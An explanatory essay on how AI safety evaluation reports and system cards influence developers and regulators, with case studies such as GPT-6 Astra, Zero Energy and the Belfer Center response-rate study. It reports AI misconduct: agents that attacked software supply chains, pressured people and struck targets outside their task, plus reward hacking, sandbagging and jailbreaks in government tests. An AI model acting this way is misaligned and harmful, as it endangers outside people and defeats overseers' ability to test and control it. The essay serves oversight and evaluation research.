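# How AI safety evaluation reports and system cards influence developers and regulators

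## What these reports are and who can act on them

An AI safety evaluation report describes how someone tested an AI model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and what they found. Most cover frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable at the time of their release, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Model developers, nonprofits, security firms and government institutes all publish these reports. Many readers have a decision to make but cannot test the model themselves. For example, an official may be drafting rules for AI companies, or a firm may be working out whether its network would withstand an attack by an AI agent.

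*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) defines evaluation as measuring an AI system's performance or impact. It adds that somebody then has to judge the measurement against a baseline, such as "safe enough", that no test supplies. The types of document differ partly in who makes this judgement.

Whoever runs the tests writes the evaluation report, mainly for people who can follow the method, such as the developer's safety staff, other testers and specialists in government. The report's evidence is the results of particular tests under stated conditions, and it may leave readers to decide what those results mean. It can appear before a model's release or months afterwards, and it can address a single narrow question.

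A system card, which some developers call a model card, is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, its safeguards and its reasons for release. The intended readers include customers, journalists and regulators. Most of the evidence comes from the developer's own tests, though some cards also summarize work by third-party evaluators, meaning testers outside the company. The developer has already decided to release the model by the time the card comes out, so a reader's objection may still change the safeguards or the next model but will seldom change that decision.

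In an audit, an independent party checks a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard. Weidinger and colleagues note that safety audits may examine a company's governance structures and documentation as well as the model's behaviour. An audit needs an existing claim or practice to check, so it tends to come later than the other documents or to recur at intervals. Its readers are those who rely on the standard, such as a board, a large customer or a regulator.

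### From the model card to the system card

The system card developed from the model card, a much shorter document. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a record of one to two pages with each released model. The proposal responded to failures that were discovered only after models were in use. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and her later work with other researchers showed that such errors disproportionately affected marginalised groups. The proposed card had nine headings, including intended use, evaluation data, and ethical considerations and caveats. Its most important requirement was that developers break down their results by group. The paper included two example cards, one for a detector of smiling faces and one for a classifier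 of toxic comments. From the start, the intended readers included policymakers and people whom a model might harm, who could use the card to seek a remedy.

Each of those example models did one job, but products often combine several models. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) gives this as the company's reason for going beyond the model card, since the same image classifier has one effect in a filter for harmful posts and another in a recommender. Meta's first system card covered the ranking of the Instagram feed. OpenAI then used the term for generative models. In *System Cards Go Hard*, Fakier tentatively names the 2022 card for the image generator DALL-E 2 as the first of these, and OpenAI's card for GPT-4 followed in March 2023.

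Developers chose what to include in the early documents, and NTIA's *AI System Disclosures*, a US government survey, shows how much the level of detail varied. Meta broke down the training data for its LLaMA model by source, including the 67% that came from one web collection, but for Llama 2 it disclosed little more than that the data was a "new mix" from public sources.

Since then, the purpose of the cards has changed. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, compared eight release documents from four developers and concluded that they now serve as a public case for releasing the model. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI illustrated risks with examples and admitted that its mitigations were limited and in some cases brittle. A year later, for GPT-4o, it rated the model's risk in each category. Anthropic's 124-page card for Claude 4, published in 2025, explained why the company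 released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that threshold called for those protections. In its 2026 report on Muse Spark, Meta separated the model's risk before safeguards (probably high in chemistry and biology) from the risk that remained after them, which it judged acceptable.

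Samadi's study is one researcher's close reading of a small set of documents, but its main criterion is sensible. Whether an outsider can follow the reasoning from a test result to the release decision matters more than page count. Google DeepMind split its account of Gemini 3 Pro across a short model card, a risk report and a supplement on methods, so a reader who sees only the card misses most of the argument.

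A reader also has to check what the developer tested. The GPT-5 that OpenAI released in August 2025 was a bundle of a fast model, a slower reasoning model, smaller fallback models and a router that chose among them. The newsletter article *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* points out that the main evaluations in OpenAI's card covered particular models in that bundle.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

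Evaluators ask what a model can do (its capabilities), what it tends to do without being told to (its propensities), and how well the measures meant to prevent harm work (its safeguards). A finding about one of these is weak evidence about the other two.

Zero Energy is a capability test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI built a simulated company network with up-to-date defences and no deliberately planted way in, then asked AI agents to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password from the research part of the network. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result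 doesn't show whether the public version of either Astra model would help an attacker.

AISI's follow-up to an August 2026 incident is an example of a report on propensity. During an evaluation, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had, without being asked, tried to slip malicious code into outside software and created fake accounts to press a human into approving it. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that AISI gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked it whether the attack would be harmful. The researchers repeatedly rewrote the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall. In some runs, the model answered that the attack would do harm and then went ahead with it.

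The data company Scale AI worked with the US government's AI testing centre to build DualChem, a set of 600 deliberately ambiguous chemistry questions in which the same procedure could serve a legitimate chemist or a poisoner. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* gives the results for about 30 models. Even when a model identified a question as potentially dual-use, it usually answered. An answer is not a failure in itself, since many such questions are innocent. Scale's researchers had expected a working safeguard to refuse based on the balance of risk and benefit, and the more worrying result is that the models' refusals did not track that balance.

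### Why a test cannot prove a model safe

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations establish a lower bound on a model's capability but cannot establish an upper one. If a model fails a task, the evaluator knows only that it failed with that set-up, budget and instructions. Their best example is a test of exploiting buffer overflows, a common type of memory error in software, in which GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded in 5% of cases. Another team then gave the model better scaffolding, the surrounding software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work. With it, the model succeeded in 71% of cases at the first attempt and in all of them when it had several tries.

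Evaluators still treat their results this way. According to RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026), AISI regards the Zero Energy result as a lower bound on what the models can do. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network and expected it to stay difficult for some time, but the models solved it on its first use.

Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about advanced AI, yet they allow one exception in principle. To assess misuse, an evaluator only has to find everything an attacker could get a model to do, not everything the model can do. A well-resourced team with access to a version of the model without safety training might manage that if the attackers are amateurs. It is much harder if the attacker is a state, and if the developer publishes the model's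 weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), attackers start in almost the same position as the evaluators. The exception does not cover harm that a model might do on its own initiative. A model could recognise a test and deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Evaluators can also place a model in a situation where it seems able to misbehave unobserved. They learn something if it misbehaves, but good behaviour might only mean that it detected the test.

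Readers can also overestimate what a result shows. The lower bound holds for the conditions of the test, and real-world conditions may be harder or easier. In Zero Energy, no human defenders were watching the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Help Net Security reported that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises organisations on cyber defence, called the result a significant step up but cautioned that it does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation today.

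### Who can act on a finding

Developers have most of the power to act on these reports. They can retrain a model, add safeguards, restrict who may use it, delay its release or withdraw it. Unless the law requires otherwise, they also choose which outsiders can test it.

The third-party evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Irregular can publish their findings as far as their agreements with developers permit, but they cannot order a developer to change anything. METR, a nonprofit in California, is best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own. Apollo Research, in London, looks for signs that a model deceives its users or developers. Irregular, a commercial security company, tests what models can do in cyberattacks.

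The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the government's science department, but it has no legal power to compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) stresses this limit, while crediting AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release. Its advantage is its connections within government. The National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design of Zero Energy and told British organisations to revisit their risk assessments when the results came out. AISI's directors can also write directly to the prime minister, as de Zoete and Burnikell did in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

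The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but an executive order now directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. CAISSI's mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, relies on voluntary agreements with developers and covers unclassified tests of risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.

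The US center is currently in a weak position. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, and reports that it has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. The center still issues guidance, including ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which agents break their operators' rules. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not released the framework when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September.

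Developers face legal obligations in some jurisdictions. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand information and evaluate a model itself, and the Commission can impose fines. In the United States, California and New York have passed laws that require frontier developers, among other things, to publish certain information.

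### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Whether any of these actors responds to a report depends in part on how they judge it. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) studied how scientific advice reaches decision makers in fields such as water management and fisheries. They distinguished three qualities. Advice is salient if it is relevant to a choice the reader faces at the time, credible if the reader believes the evidence is technically adequate, and legitimate if the reader regards the process behind it as unbiased and fair to those with a stake in it. A minister and a developer can therefore judge the same report differently. Cash and colleagues found that advice that falls too low on any one of these qualities tends to go unused, however well it does on the others.

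CAISI's 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, shows how a report can be salient to readers who have reason to doubt its legitimacy and credibility. The assessment is clearly useful to an American official deciding whether an agency may use Chinese models. It is also salient to a regulator in a third country that is weighing the same model. But according to NIST, the centre's tasks include guarding American technology against "burdensome" foreign regulation and helping to ensure US dominance of international standards, which makes it an awkward judge of a Chinese competitor. This weakens the assessment's legitimacy for that regulator, and may weaken its credibility too. Readers who cannot check a technical result judge it by its source, as Cash and colleagues observe, and they discount it if they suspect that interests shaped it. They could do so even if the measurements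 were entirely sound.

Efforts to make a report more influential can make it less credible. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. According to the account carried by ABC News, some observers think this could bring the centre prominence and money. Critics fear that officials will alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. Readers who share that fear could find a future report harder to believe, even if it matters more to the president's staff.

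## Checking whether a report changed anything

Developers' and governments' responses to evaluation reports range from a polite letter to a ban, so anyone checking whether a report had influence has to decide beforehand which responses count. It helps to use separate scales for developers and governments, since they have different powers and leave different records.

### Two scales of influence

The lowest step on the developer scale is acknowledgement, where a developer confirms it has seen a finding or comments on it. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, released the results of covert tests on Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), investigators needed less than 12 hours per platform to get past the safeguards and obtain information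 that could help someone carry out an attack. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all replied in writing, describing their work on safeguards. OpenAI also asked where some details in the attack plans had come from. The replies are good evidence that the companies read the findings, but weak evidence that any of them did something new as a result.

At the next level, the developer changes the model, its safeguards or the terms of access. At the level above that, the developer also says publicly that the finding led to the change. Saying so doesn't make anyone safer by itself, but without it outsiders can seldom connect the change to the report.

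The strongest check is to repeat the original test on the changed model and confirm that the problem has gone or shrunk. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of tests, fixes and further tests before a developer decides on release (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a more formal version, in which evaluators recommend a period for repairs and then check whether the developer has dealt with the concern. Outsiders often can't do this at present. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that companies frequently update their systems without giving third parties the access they would need for a new assessment.

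The scale for governments is shorter, with three steps. An official or legislator may cite a finding, an agency may issue advice because of it, or a public authority may take binding action, such as an order, a fine or a new legal duty. Senator Maggie Hassan cited the GAO results in a call for legislation on the day of their release. She had requested the tests, so she was presumably worried already, and her statement is weak evidence that the results changed her mind. The National Cyber Security Centre reached the second step when it issued advice to British organisations after the Zero Energy test.

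In June 2026, the US Commerce Department took binding action by issuing an export control directive that suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that, by Anthropic's account, the reason was a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic called the issue narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position, though it had an obvious interest in describing the matter that way. If that account is right, the most forceful step on the government scale followed from evidence the developer had not seen in full, so the strength of a government's reaction is a poor guide to the quality of the finding behind it.

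### The Belfer Center study

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published on 18 November 2026, has the broadest figures on how often these responses happen. For the paper, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler looked for public evidence that companies and governments had responded to outside evaluations.

They began with 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. From these they extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, or roughly two and a half per report. They counted findings instead of reports because a developer may fix one problem that a report identifies and leave another alone.

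Most of the 1,120 findings gave no one, or no particular company, a reason to act. The authors kept 211 that met four conditions. A finding had to be adverse and empirical, so an argument that a model might be dangerous was not enough. It had to concern a model or developer that the reader could identify, so that someone could look for that company's response. It also had to describe something that might pose a credible safety hazard under the developers' own public safety frameworks, which are their rules for which test results call for which safeguards or decisions.

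This last condition makes the study harder for developers to dismiss, because they can't easily object that the authors invented a concern and then blamed the industry for ignoring it. But it also excludes from the count any harm that the frameworks don't cover, however well an evaluator documented it.

Of the 211 findings, 179 also met the authors' predefined criteria for significant risk. For each of these, they looked for a documented response, meaning a specific mitigation proportionate to the risk, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction. The company had to have publicly described the mitigation and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The authors found such a response for 25 of the 179 findings (14.0%) and none for the other 154 (86.0%).

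To study government responses, the authors used the larger group of 211. They documented some policy uptake, meaning traceable use of a finding by a government or legislature, for 40 of them (19%). Only one of the 40 involved binding action. The June export order is an example of binding action, but it may not be the one the authors counted, because they traced responses to published evaluation reports, and a government can act on a jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards) that it learned about in another way.

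On the two scales, the study's test for companies sits at the third of the four steps. A company that acknowledged a finding, or fixed the problem without mentioning who found it, counts among the 154. A company that announced a fix and credited the evaluator could count among the 25 even if nobody had checked that the fix worked. The test for governments starts much lower, so the 14% and the 19% are not comparable and don't show that governments respond to evaluations more readily than developers do.

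### How much the 86% can bear

The paper concludes only that there is "limited public evidence" that developers consistently respond in ways others can attribute and verify. The data do not support a headline claiming that AI companies ignore 86% of serious safety findings.

The main reason is that developers may fix problems without announcing it. A company might not want to describe a new safeguard to the people trying to defeat it. It might also include the fix in a larger update, or not want to draw attention to a problem in the earlier version. The 14% is therefore a minimum for the share of findings that developers acted on, provided the authors read the public record correctly.

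How far the true figure is above the floor depends on how many of the 154 findings developers fixed without credit, which outsiders cannot determine from public documents. If that fraction is *s*, developers fixed (25 + 154*s*) / 179 of all the findings. If they silently fixed a quarter of the 154, or about 39, the total is 64 and the share is 36%. If they silently fixed half, the total is 102 and the share is 57%. The overall share reaches one half if they silently fixed about 65 of the 154, or 42%.

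So a moderate number of unreported fixes would change the results a good deal, but they would still be concerning. Even if developers had quietly fixed half, 77 findings of significant risk would remain without an adequate fix.

A silent fix also isn't necessarily evidence of influence, since the developer may have found the same flaw in its own tests and fixed it before anyone there read the outside report. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that half of the silent fixes would have happened anyway.

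| Share of the 154 fixed silently | Findings fixed, out of 179 | Share fixed | Share fixed because of the outside finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 14% | 14% |
| A quarter | 64 | 36% | 25% |
| Half | 102 | 57% | 35% |

The table still counts all 25 credited fixes at face value, but some of the credit may be undeserved. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier developers, lists confirming a developer's evaluations or claims among the purposes of third-party assessment. An evaluator hired to confirm a result will often report a weakness that the developer has already scheduled for repair. The developer might then credit the evaluator in the system card for a change it would have made anyway. That credit could still be honest, since the outside finding may have raised the developer's confidence or moved the date forward.

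There is some indirect evidence that developers often have the chance to find a flaw first. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps the evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them, and 68% of the 519 evaluations were internal. This count doesn't measure how often internal and outside teams found the same problem, but it makes the worry about false credit reasonable.

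False credit can distort the estimate less than silent fixes can, because it can remove at most 25 findings from the count, while silent fixes could in principle add 154. If developers had already planned five of the 25 credited changes, the share of outside findings that caused a fix would fall from 14% to 11%. If they had planned half of them, it would fall to 7%. The 14% figure is probably too low as an estimate of how often developers fix the problems found. It could be too high or too low as an estimate of how often outside findings cause fixes, although the true share could be further above 14% than below it.

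The word "proportionate" is another source of uncertainty, because two sensible readers could disagree about whether a new refusal rule is an adequate response to a finding that a model helps with dangerous chemistry. The count of 154 findings without an adequate response would therefore rise or fall depending on how strictly the reader judges. If ten verdicts changed in either direction, their share of all findings would move by about six percentage points, which would not change the general result.

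Developers had less than four months to respond to a finding from August 2026 before the study appeared, but more than three and a half years to respond to one from March 2023. They may still fix some of the problems found later. But a response that comes after the developer has replaced the model is of little use to the people who used it in the meantime, so a long deadline would overstate how well the companies responded.

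The 179 findings are also not independent. Several may come from one report, and one new classifier may address several at once. A single developer that habitually credits outsiders, or habitually doesn't, could noticeably change the total. This doesn't bias the 14% in a known direction, but the usual margin of error would be too narrow.

### Findings that never reach the count

A study of published reports misses findings that were never published. Some agreements between evaluators and developers contain an exit clause that lets the developer withhold adverse findings from the public. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that the public may then learn only that the review took place. By contrast, four developers gave METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report without requiring the right to approve the text.

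Other findings never reach a developer. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) describes researchers who find flaws but have no legal protection or established channel for reporting them. Many keep quiet, and others tell only one developer even though other developers' models have the same flaw.

These gaps could distort the response rate in either direction. An evaluator working privately with a developer may get a serious flaw fixed and never publish it, which would make the rate too low. A developer may also use an exit clause to suppress a finding it does not intend to act on, which would make the rate too high. The study's 14% covers only findings that became public, so it would be unwise to apply it to private testing.

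Some reports are also easier to follow up than others. GAO named the four platforms it tested but did not say in its detailed findings which platform produced which result, and it withheld its prompts and methods. There is good reason to withhold instructions for defeating safeguards, but these omissions mean that if Google, for example, announced a new safeguard, an outsider could not match it to a particular GAO result or repeat the test.

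### One binding case out of 211

The figure for binding action looks even worse than the figure for developers, partly because many of the bodies that read these reports, including AISI and CAISI, have no power to bind anyone. A low count of orders and fines therefore reflects limited legal powers as well as how seriously officials took the findings.

It may also reflect how governments use evidence. A legislator who reads reports for two years and then drafts a bill may not cite any single finding in it, so a method that traces individual findings to identifiable uses would miss the reports' influence. Citations can also overstate influence, because officials often quote evidence for a position they already hold. Some of the 40 cases of uptake may therefore have changed no decision.

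### Evidence that a finding caused a change

A finding caused a change if, without the finding, the developer would have made the change later or not at all. Nobody can observe what the developer would have done otherwise, so the evidence has to come from records and comparisons.

The simplest record to check is a date. If an evaluator can show that it sent a finding on 3 March, and the developer's planning documents first mention the repair on 10 March, the finding could have prompted the repair. If the repair was already on the developer's list in February, the finding can't have put it there. Longpre and Appel propose a standard form for reporting AI flaws, which would help here if it recorded the exact model version and the day the developer received the report. Publication dates are a poor substitute because a developer has often had the findings for weeks before the public reads them.

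Before-and-after tests show whether the model's behaviour changed if the evaluator repeats the same test under the same conditions and runs enough trials. GAO agreed with Anthropic that GAO's own tests had too few trials for statistical significance and covered only one point in time. With few trials, chance can look like an improvement. Suppose a jailbreak works in three of five attempts before a repair and in one of five afterwards. If the repair did nothing and four of the ten attempts were going to succeed anyway, chance alone would put three or more of those successes in the first five about 26% of the time. With 100 attempts on each side and the same success rates, chance would produce such a result less than one time in a million.

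Tests of AI agents need even more trials. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies evaluations, told NPR that sources of variance increase as the scope widens from a model to a system to several agents working together. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research cautioned that we often learn little from results beyond the specific settings of the test. A developer could pass a retest by blocking the evaluator's exact prompts without fixing the underlying weakness, so a good retest includes new prompts that the developer has not seen.

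Even a clear improvement after a report doesn't show that the report caused it. To establish that, the evaluator needs to know why the developer made the change, and usually only the developer can say. An acknowledgment in a system card is weak evidence, especially since *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that cards vary widely in how they describe outside involvement and often give no detail on methods. A formal statement from the developer would be stronger evidence. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes terms under which Apollo Research is to work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell its readers so.

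A similar attestation could cover fixes. The developer would state when it first knew of the flaw, whether it had already planned a repair, and what it changed after the report arrived. The developer could still give a slanted account, but its claims would be precise enough that later documents or a former employee might contradict them.

The most convincing evidence would come from comparing reported flaws with similar ones that nobody reported. Models often improve between versions for reasons unrelated to any report, and the unreported flaws show how much of the improvement would have happened anyway. For example, an evaluator might find two groups of jailbreaks that each succeed 60% of the time, report one group, and withhold the other for six weeks. If the reported group succeeds 10% of the time in the next version of the model and the unreported group 40%, the report plausibly accounts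 for the 30-point difference.

This design may understate the report's effect, because a good repair may also block jailbreaks the developer was never told about. The more serious problem is ethical, because an evaluator who withholds a dangerous flaw leaves people exposed to it. A short delay might be acceptable for minor flaws, with the order of reporting chosen at random, but not for a flaw that could help someone build a weapon.

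Evaluators may not need to set up a comparison group. Longpre and Appel describe cases where a researcher reports a flaw to only one of several affected developers. The other developers' models then form a rough comparison group until the finding becomes public. Because the companies differ in many other ways, the comparison works best if someone tested all their models with the same method before and after the report.

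Repeated public testing could supply those measurements. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker from the safety company Gray Swan that covers 17 benchmarks. One of them measures reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. If the rate falls sharply in Google's next version while the rates of other poor performers stay the same, that would suggest, but not prove, that the tracker led Google to reduce reward hacking. Google might have been working on the problem already, or might have trained its model to do well on that particular benchmark.

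Claims about influence on governments need the same scrutiny. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, describing that summer's breach of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Outside evaluators had investigated the breach, but that doesn't show that their work led to the lawsuit. The breach was also widely known, and the state might well have sued without their reports. To support a claim of influence, an evaluator would need to find its evidence in the complaint, or learn from the state's lawyers that they had drawn on its report when they decided to sue.

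## Tying test results to a decision in advance

It is easier to show that a finding changed a developer's behaviour if the developer wrote down beforehand how it would respond. Frontier developers do this in their published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines the frameworks of twelve companies. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that each company sets its own standard of acceptable risk because no universal one exists. An evaluator who knows a company's rules can design a test around a question the company has promised to answer.

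### How a framework turns a result into a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good example because the company applied its cybersecurity rules to several releases in 2026. The rules start from a threat model, an account of how a capability could lead to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks a capability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, not possible in the same way without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

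Deciding what meets these criteria takes a lot of judgement. In the April 2025 revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research. If an evaluator now finds that a model is alarmingly persuasive, the framework no longer requires a response.

OpenAI then sets thresholds for each tracked capability. A model is High in cybersecurity if it can automate either whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI has to decide what counts as hardened and how many systems count as "many". *OpenAI rewrote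 its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the revision, calls the High threshold vague and points out that AI could greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates their work.

Nobody can test a model on all the world's critical systems, so OpenAI uses proxy tests for the threshold. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance that suggest a model may have crossed the real one. Testers are supposed to use the strongest settings, the best available scaffolding and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If more evidence is needed, OpenAI can order a "deep dive", such as an expert attack on the model or an outside assessment. It then decides by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including the quality of the tests, rather than by the scores alone. This is reasonable, since a model may have seen a benchmark's answers in training, but it also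 gives a company room to explain away a score it dislikes.

The safety margin is the least developed part. Because a test result is only a lower bound on what a model can do, a cautious company acts before the score reaches the threshold. OpenAI promises to account for this uncertainty and to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross the threshold, but the framework gives no figure for the margin. A figure would be simple to use. If the indicative threshold is 70% on some benchmark, and better scaffolding has typically added 15 points in the months after a model's first test, a company that wanted its decision to hold for those months would act at 55%.

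When a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must protect it from theft and have safeguards against misuse before external release. For large-scale internal use, OpenAI must also have safeguards against the model causing harm on its own initiative. At the Critical threshold, it must halt development until it has specified safeguards and security standards good enough for that level. OpenAI's staff set out the evidence in a Safeguards Report, which matches each route to severe harm with a protection and a measure of how well it works. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but according to the same critique, it is very unclear how much assurance about misuse would be enough.

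OpenAI may also relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that the revised policy split safety experts, although several praised OpenAI for publishing it.

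At OpenAI, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group, whose members are appointed by the company's leadership, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision and can do so without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Outside evaluators have no vote, and OpenAI promises to involve them only where it thinks a release warrants deeper testing and such testing is "available and feasible". The advisory group's members are probably the most important readers of any outside report meant to affect a release.

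### "High" as a precaution

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The company wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule it out. It had already announced that it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach that level. The missing margin did little harm here because OpenAI, when in doubt, treated the model as having crossed the threshold. It could do so because a High model can still go on sale with the right safeguards.

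It was less clear which safeguards the model needed, and a threshold settles little if the company and its critics disagree about that. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the protections against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) that the framework requires for large-scale internal use. OpenAI read the requirement as applying only if a High model could also act autonomously over long periods. The framework's table lists the requirement without that condition, but the description of the risk beside it mentions such autonomy, so each side could cite the text.

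### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model then in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then tightened isolation and network controls, extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not yet meet the new controls.

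This response to a test was quick but weaker than the framework suggests. In February, "cannot rule out" had been enough for OpenAI to treat a model as High. If it had applied the same logic in August, it would have treated Astra as Critical and halted development until it had specified suitable standards. Instead, it stopped only the work that fell short of its new controls. OpenAI could argue that those controls were the standards, or that a possible Critical model does not require a halt. The framework permits either argument. In the framework, OpenAI also expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August it was still promising a revision.

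OpenAI confirmed the designation on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence in unusual detail. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on it, and found and used two zero-days. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host computer, and went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI erred on the side of caution in confirming the designation, because the threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, and a browser and an operating system are arguably not many.

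OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, but because of the designation it initially limited the model's advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. A programme for defenders, called Daybreak Blue, was to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. OpenAI therefore acted on the test result despite the possible disruption to its customers.

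The evidence that the safeguards were sufficient is harder to assess. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the framework doesn't set an adequate refusal rate, and other layers of protection are supposed to catch some of the requests Astra doesn't refuse. OpenAI also planted decoy targets around very difficult tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

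The UK's AISI got a very different result. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that no real systems were involved. The results may differ partly because OpenAI counted attempts while AISI counted completed attacks, and a more capable model will complete more of the attacks it tries. Even so, Astra must have attempted some attacks in AISI's runs. A company that relied on OpenAI's test alone would have thought its model behaved better than it did.

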